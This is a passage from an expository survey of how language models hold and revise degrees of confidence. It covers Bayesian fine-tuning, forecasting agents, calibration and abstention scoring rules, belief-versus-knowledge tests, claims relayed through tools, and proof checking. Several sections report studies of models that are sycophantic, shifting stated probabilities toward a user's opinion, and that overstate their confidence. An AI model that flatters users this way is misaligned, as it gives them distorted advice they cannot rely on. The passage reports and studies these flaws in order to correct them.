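One remedy is to train the model on Bayesian answers. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines models that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model picks one of three flights for a user and then learns which one the user preferred. It can use this feedback to infer how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. An earlier study had trained one copy of Gemma 2 9B on the user's actual choices and another on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian, which are sometimes wrong.

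The copy that learned from the Bayesian agreed with the Bayesian's recommendation 84% of the time, against 69% for the copy that learned from the true choices. The untrained model was near the chance level of 33%. The trained copies probably differed because the true choice in an early round depends on preferences that nobody could yet infer, so it teaches the model little about what to conclude from the evidence. The comparison favours the first copy, since it was trained to agree with the Bayesian.

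Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore used probes to extract each model's beliefs about the user and fed them into the exact formula for choosing a flight. This raised agreement with the Bayesian by 2 points for the Bayes-trained model, to 86%, and by 9 points for the other, to 78%. So the Bayes-trained model was already using most of the information it had about the user, while the other had information that it did not use. When they inserted a different belief into each network, the Bayes-trained model's recommendation changed largely as it should, scoring 0.77 on a scale where chance is 0.5. The other model scored 0.52.

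This is good evidence that training can give a model something that works like a credence, at least for flights. The insertion worked only when it covered many tokens and several layers at once, so the belief has no single location. The same overall pattern appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

Atwell and colleagues trained the smallest Llama 3.2 in two ways that reward consistency with Bayes' rule, and both reduced its errors. The results for sycophancy are mixed. One method, which trains on the model's most Bayesian answers, cut the extra effect of the user's opinion over a stranger's from 1.16 to 0.12 in log odds. But the effect of a stranger's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, so the model had learned to defer to strangers as well as the user. The other method, which trains the model to prefer the more Bayesian of two answers, cut the total effect of opinions from 1.16 to 0.70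 but left more of the bias towards the user than the first method did.

### Numbers or words

Another remedy is to store a model's beliefs outside it, without changing the model. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built an agent that searches the web to forecast events. After each search, the agent rewrites a short record of its probability estimate, the main evidence on each side and the open questions. The language model chooses the new probability by judgment, without a formula.

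Murphy compared this with explicit Bayesian updating on the same search results. A model rated from 0 to 10 how typical each result would be if the event were going to happen, and if it were not. The method adds 0.5 to both ratings, takes the logarithm of their ratio, multiplies it by a factor α and adds it to the log odds. With ratings of 8 and 3 and an α of 0.35, a credence of 0.5 rises to about 0.58. The factor α reduces the size of each update because search results often repeat one another, and full updates would count the same news several times.

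The written record scored 70.4 on 80 questions and the best explicit method scored 65.7, on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. Starting probabilities without any search scored 63.1. Murphy treats these as exploratory point estimates. The explicit method scored lower than the written record even though its α was the value that worked best on the same questions, which should have raised its score. However, 80 questions is a small sample. When Murphy compared two versions of the explicit method, which are more similar to each other than to the written record, the 95% interval for the difference in their errors included zero. The gap between the written record and the explicit method is larger, but its size is uncertain.

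This is consistent with the success of explicit calculation in ProteinWorld, where the prompt gave the likelihoods. Here a model guessed them from web pages, and Bayes' rule can't correct bad estimates. It may also be easier for a model to weigh an article as a whole than to rate how typical it would be in each of two imagined futures.

The agent's written probability can change without new evidence. In one run, the agent was forecasting whether the site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Its probability stayed at 0.65 for several searches, then dropped to 0.28 when it submitted its forecast. According to Murphy, the drop came when the model finally connected two things it had already found, which suggested that the site's maps were images that someone had to redraw by hand. An ideal Bayesian would have made the connection at once, but a reasoner with limited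 time sometimes learns by thinking further about what it has already found. The event did not happen, so the late change made the forecast more accurate.

Over about 400 questions, adding a written record to an otherwise identical agent raised the score by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 points for Gemini 3 Flash, but made no clear difference for GPT-5.4.

### Whether there is anything to revise

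Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models have no beliefs. On their account, a model learns which words follow which and produces both true and false sentences by the same process, a random walk through a network of possible continuations. More data and parameters make the word probabilities more accurate but do not turn them into judgments about the world. If they are right, the studies above measure the consistency of models' text rather than of their beliefs.

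The description of the process is right, but it proves less than they suggest. One could also describe a person typing an email as moving from word to word with certain probabilities, and this would leave out how the person arrives at them. The evidence on how a model arrives at its probabilities is mixed. Sobotka and colleagues found that the hidden states of their models contained estimates, such as the opponent's type, that a simple formula could not get from the moves themselves. In the Bayes-trained flight model, changing such an estimate changed the recommendation. These states function partly as beliefs do, though Sobotka and colleagues say that the ones they found need not be beliefs in the philosopher's sense.

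Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, hold that researchers who ascribe credences to a model mean it literally. They think it plausible that models have credences, although the evidence is inconclusive. Their main worry is that even if models do have credences, the methods for finding them may not track them, in which case most published figures would be wrong. This worry is hard to dismiss because stated numbers, token probabilities and probes disagree.

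Atwell and colleagues reply that what goes on inside a model doesn't matter for their purposes. They treat a stated probability as a "behavioral commitment", because someone who relies on the model's advice gets only the number. If a model gives a statement a probability of 0.7, then raises it to 0.95 after being told only that the user believes the statement, they count it as sycophantic.

This is convincing for a model that gives advice but weaker for one that acts. For a model that acts, a stated probability is useful only if it predicts what the model will do, and in Sobotka and colleagues' games it often did not. A designer could instead infer the model's credence from its choices, as philosophers have long done with bets. A robot that grasps the glass at once but dries its gripper before lifting the vase worth 50 behaves as if its credence in "wet" were between about 0.024 and 0.12.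 But this inference assumes that the robot picks the action with the lowest expected cost, and the models in the games often failed to pick the action that was best given their own beliefs.

A designer can avoid much of the dispute by using the language model only to supply or update the credence, and having the program store it and apply the threshold. Filbry and colleagues recommend such an explicit record even for models that can do the calculation unaided, because it keeps separate conversations consistent and people can inspect it.

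## Checking claims with degrees of support

A program that stores credences outside a language model can also report them. Many systems that check claims, such as those that compare a draft article with its sources, mark each claim "supported" or "not supported". They could instead give a probability, or abstain when they have too little evidence. Like the robot's report that its gripper is "not wet", the labels omit the degree of support, so the reader cannot tell a claim that only just passed from one that is almost certain. This matters most when a conclusion depends on many claims.

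### Twenty steps that are each probably right

Suppose a system checks a twenty-step argument and passes any step that is at least 95% likely to be right. If each step is exactly 95% likely to be right and errors are independent, the probability that all twenty are right is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The argument therefore probably contains a mistake even though every step passed, because small risks add up, as in the lottery problem.

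Errors are rarely independent in practice. Every step in the table is right with probability 0.95, but how the errors depend on each other differs from row to row.

| How the errors are related | Probability that all twenty steps are right |
|---|---|
| Every argument contains exactly one error | 0 |
| Independent | 0.36 |
| One argument in ten rests on a misreading, which makes each of its steps wrong half the time | 0.90 |
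| The steps are all right or all wrong | 0.95 |

The pass mark alone is therefore a poor guide to whether the whole argument is right. A designer who wants 0.95 confidence in a 20-step argument, and doesn't know how the errors are related, needs 1 − 0.05/20 = 0.9975 for each step. If the errors were independent, 0.9974 would be enough, so allowing for correlation barely raises the requirement. The requirement is hard to meet, though, because few checkers can justify a confidence of 0.9975 in anything.

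Correlation helps in the table because it gathers the errors into fewer arguments. It does harm when the checker makes the same mistakes as the argument's author. Suppose the steps are independent and the checker passes every right step and catches 90% of the wrong ones. An argument that passes then has a 0.90 probability of being entirely right. But if half of the errors come from a misconception the checker shares, so that it always misses them, and it still catches 90% of the rest, that probability falls to 0.57. Running the same checker again raises it only to 0.59, even if the checker's other mistakes are independent each time.

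### Making guesses unprofitable

Tests of language models usually give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine grade this way. They argue that this is one reason models keep confidently stating falsehoods.

The proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points and abstaining earns 0. A system that is right with probability *p* earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average by answering, which is above 0 exactly when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). Setting *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*) makes this threshold equal to a confidence target *t*, so answering scores better on average than abstaining only when *p* is above *t*.

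| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering at a credence of 0.6 | Average score for answering at a credence of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3. The wet-gripper calculation started with the losses and worked out a break-even credence, whereas here the designer chooses the credence and works out the penalty. Kalai and colleagues want the test to state the confidence target in each question because people don't agree on how much harm a wrong answer does in general. Even a somewhat arbitrary target is fair if the test-taker knows it.

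The rule has to apply to whatever the user relies on. With a target of 0.75, a system scored on each step of the twenty-step argument gains 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.8 points per step on average, so it should assert every step. A system scored on the whole argument loses about 1.6 points on average by asserting it, so it should abstain.

A single target also separates answers only into those above it and those below it. To reward an exact credence, one can average the score over all targets. Multiplying every score by 1 − *t* changes no decision, and a right answer then scores 1 − *t* while a wrong one scores −*t*. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses this form, in which answering scores *p* − *t* on average, where *p* is the probability of being right. If the system states a credence *c* and is counted as answering for every target below *c*, then averaging over all targets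 from 0 to 1 gives a right answer *c* − *c*²/2 and a wrong one −*c*²/2. The expected score, *pc* − *c*²/2, is highest when *c* equals *p*, so the system does best by stating its real probability of being right. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a training reward in this way. The reward is 1 or 0 for correctness minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome.

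### Whether stated confidence is accurate

A checker is calibrated if about 80% of the claims it gives a probability of 0.8 are true, and likewise for other probabilities. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 0.47 for a DeepSeek reasoning model to 0.85 for a small Gemma model. Gemini 3 Flash's average stated confidence was 0.89, with a gap of 0.50. The exam probably exaggerates the problem, because its creators left out questions that leading models of the time could answer.

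*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports more favourable results. On its private multiple-choice questions, two leading models had better Brier scores than the human tester, though the comparison was with only one person. Larger models and more reasoning generally gave better results, but newer models were not always better calibrated, and Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently underconfident.

Research mathematics is a harder test. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. A calibrated model would have settled at least about half. The model was highly overconfident, but more often than not it gave higher probabilities to the conjectures it settled than to those it didn't.

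Numbers like these are still useful, because a designer can correct them. If the claims a model rates at 0.9 turn out to be true 60% of the time, the program can treat 0.9 as 0.6. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) cites evidence that models that judge other models' answers are overconfident, so they need such a correction too. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses answers with known grades to set a limit on how uncertain a judge may be. Above the limit, the judge searches the web, and if it is still too uncertain, it passes the case to a person. With high statistical confidence, the judge's error rate on the verdicts it gives stays below a level the designer chooses. The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to set the limit.

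### Whether models act on a stated target

A model with reasonable confidence may still ignore the scoring rule. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, added the rule to 4,326 factual questions and gave them to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the target rose, but at targets of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored below zero, which is worse than never answering.

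They also tried a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's ordinary accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, but raised its score from 0.46 to 0.55 under a stated penalty of 1. A company that picks its models by accuracy would therefore reject this method, even though it makes them more reliable.

Wang and colleagues found that models kept answering almost everything when told the penalty for wrong answers, which ranged from 0.1 to 100, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide. Applying the rule externally to the models' stated confidence improved all ten models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam. With penalties of 10 or more, however, all ten still scored below zero, because their confidence was too inaccurate for them to do better than answering nothing.

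*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows why counting abstentions can mislead. It tested twelve versions of four small open models. At a target of 0.75, adding a line telling the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, a higher target made the models abstain slightly less. One model treated up to 40% of the questions inconsistently, for instance declining a question at one target and answering it at a higher one.

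Poor self-knowledge was not the only cause. Moon also showed the models their own answer, told them how probable it was that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it. On a scale where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the target scores 0, they averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B, a larger model, reached 0.46, but raising the target still hardly changed how often it abstained on its own questions.

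Moon then had a program, rather than the models, decide whether to give each answer. The program asked each model whether its answer was right, corrected the resulting probability using graded examples, and gave the answer only if the corrected probability was above the target.

| Target | Questions answered | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 89% |

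This is how a target should work, but the graded examples came from the same set of questions as the test. When Moon corrected the probabilities on one collection of trivia questions and applied the correction to another, the program answered too many questions at the 0.75 target and scored worse than if it had always abstained.

Models can also be trained to follow a target, with mixed results so far. After Moon trained one model at targets of 0.5 and 0.9, it answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, though a lower target should lead to more answers. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to over 90%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that training with a fixed penalty teaches only one target, and reports a method that lets a single model follow many. Moon's models were small and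 the others date mostly from 2025, so newer ones may follow a target better. Until a designer has tested that, it is safer to put the target in the surrounding program and recheck the correction whenever the questions change.

### Telling belief from knowledge and fact

A checker also has to assess claims about what people believe or know. If the tablets are dangerous, "The patient believes that the tablets are harmless" can still be true, but "The patient knows that the tablets are harmless" cannot, because only true things can be known.

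Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested 15 language models on such distinctions with KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. The models had a weak grasp of the principle that knowledge implies truth. The 2025 journal version covers 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models. When the belief was someone else's ("Mary believes that…"), the newer models' accuracy was only 1.6% lower for false beliefs than for true ones.

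Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025) quotes an example from James Zou, who led the study. A user tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. The model explains that the 10% figure is a myth instead of answering "10%".

The example suggests that the model answers a different question, and a later retest supports this. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, asked ten open models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", with 18 different ways of expressing the belief. With "believe", the models were 28 points more accurate when X was true than when it was false. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously doubt" the models were 14 points more accurate when X was false. On false claims,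 models answered correctly 25% of the time when their written reasoning checked whether X was true, and 76% of the time when it did not. Telling the models not to check the facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81% for "believe" and similar verbs.

The models can therefore keep the two questions apart, at least when told to. But the right answer in this test is always "yes", so the models may have improved partly because they became more inclined to agree. Nguyen and Salim varied the position of "yes" among the options, but this doesn't rule out that explanation. They also didn't test closed models. In a separate experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 almost always predicted correctly that a character with a false belief would act on it, while GPT-4o was erratic.

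Hintikka's separate operators for knowledge and belief already distinguish "X" from "the user believes that X" without degrees of belief, and a program can store the two as separate entries. Degrees help only when one of the two is uncertain. The five largest models in Nguyen and Salim's study did well with users who said they were 80% confident of a false claim, but much worse with users who said they were 100% confident.

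### Claims that come back from a tool

Agents built on language models often call tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, and treat the results as observations. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) point out in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that the tool may itself be a language model. In their example, an agent asks a "risk expert" tool about a task. The tool passes the question to another model, which replies "High risk", and the agent's software records this guess the same way it would record a sensor reading. One model may also claim that a task deserves priority and a second may call the analysis correct, after which the system marks the claim "validated" even though neither model has observed anything new.

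Romanchuk and Bondar define a claim's warrant as the observations behind the claim and the accepted rules of inference used to derive it from them. One claim has a stronger warrant than another if it rests on more observations or better rules, so warrants are ordered but have no numerical values. Romanchuk and Bondar also sort tools into three classes. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, report on the world, and computations transform observations by a fixed procedure. Generators, such as language models, produce claims that should always count as weak, regardless of how they reach the agent.

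This would stop the "risk expert" from passing as a sensor, but it is too strict about second opinions. Suppose the agent gives a claim a credence of 0.5, and a second model endorses 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Its endorsement should raise the credence to about 0.9. If the second model shares the agent's misconceptions and endorses 60% of false claims, the credence should rise only to 0.61. A language model's verdict can therefore be evidence, like a noisy sensor's reading, if someone has measured its error rates on the relevant kind of claim. Romanchuk and Bondar say that a better model does not remove the problem. That is true of the software that confuses the categories, but a model that makes fewer errors, and errors more independent of the agent's, does provide better evidence.

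The classes are also too lenient with database results. An agent could save the expert's guess in a database and read it back the next day as the result of a query. So the record of support has to stay with the claim. This record also makes the claim easier to revise. If a source turns out to be unreliable, the program can find every claim that rests on it and recalculate. If two claims rest on the same source, the program can avoid counting the evidence twice.

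Knowing the source can also distort a judgment. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, reports that GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of the same national-security argument at 0.36 on average when the prompt attributed it to the anti-war group CODEPINK, and at 0.64 when it named College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the two ratings were almost equal. Loi does not conclude that models should ignore sources, since it matters who is speaking and what they stand to gain when a claim rests on their word. But the model's written explanations tended to merge three separate questions into one score: whether CODEPINK would really make the argument, how far to trust CODEPINK, and how good the argument is. A checker that recorded the source and the strength of the argument separately would let a reader see which of them lowered the rating.

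### Where yes or no is the right answer

Loi accepts that the source should not count when one can inspect the claim directly. Formal proofs are the clearest case. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by a fixed rule from axioms, definitions or earlier steps. A yes-or-no verdict is appropriate here. It doesn't matter whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof. An accepted proof with twenty thousand steps is as reliable as one with twenty, because the checker never accepts a step just because it is probably correct. Only a fault in the checker could make its verdict wrong, and its designers keep the part that checks the steps small so that people can inspect it.

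Confidence that the formal statement says what its author meant remains a matter of degree. Someone who wants a theorem about all integers may accidentally state it only for those from 0 upwards. A theorem's conditions may also be impossible to meet. For example, if *n* stands for a natural number, the checker will accept a proof of any conclusion about every *n* below 0, since there are none. A reader can become more confident in the translation by trying examples or comparing two people's independent versions, but not by checking more steps of the proof.

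Doubt about a proof's premises also carries over to its conclusion. Suppose an engineer proves that a bridge will hold if two measurements are correct. Each measurement has a 0.95 probability of being correct, and the engineer is 98% sure that the formal statement describes the real bridge. If we don't know how the errors are related, the probability that the bridge will hold is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.88. The checker should still report "proved", but the engineer needs to see those three probabilities beside it.
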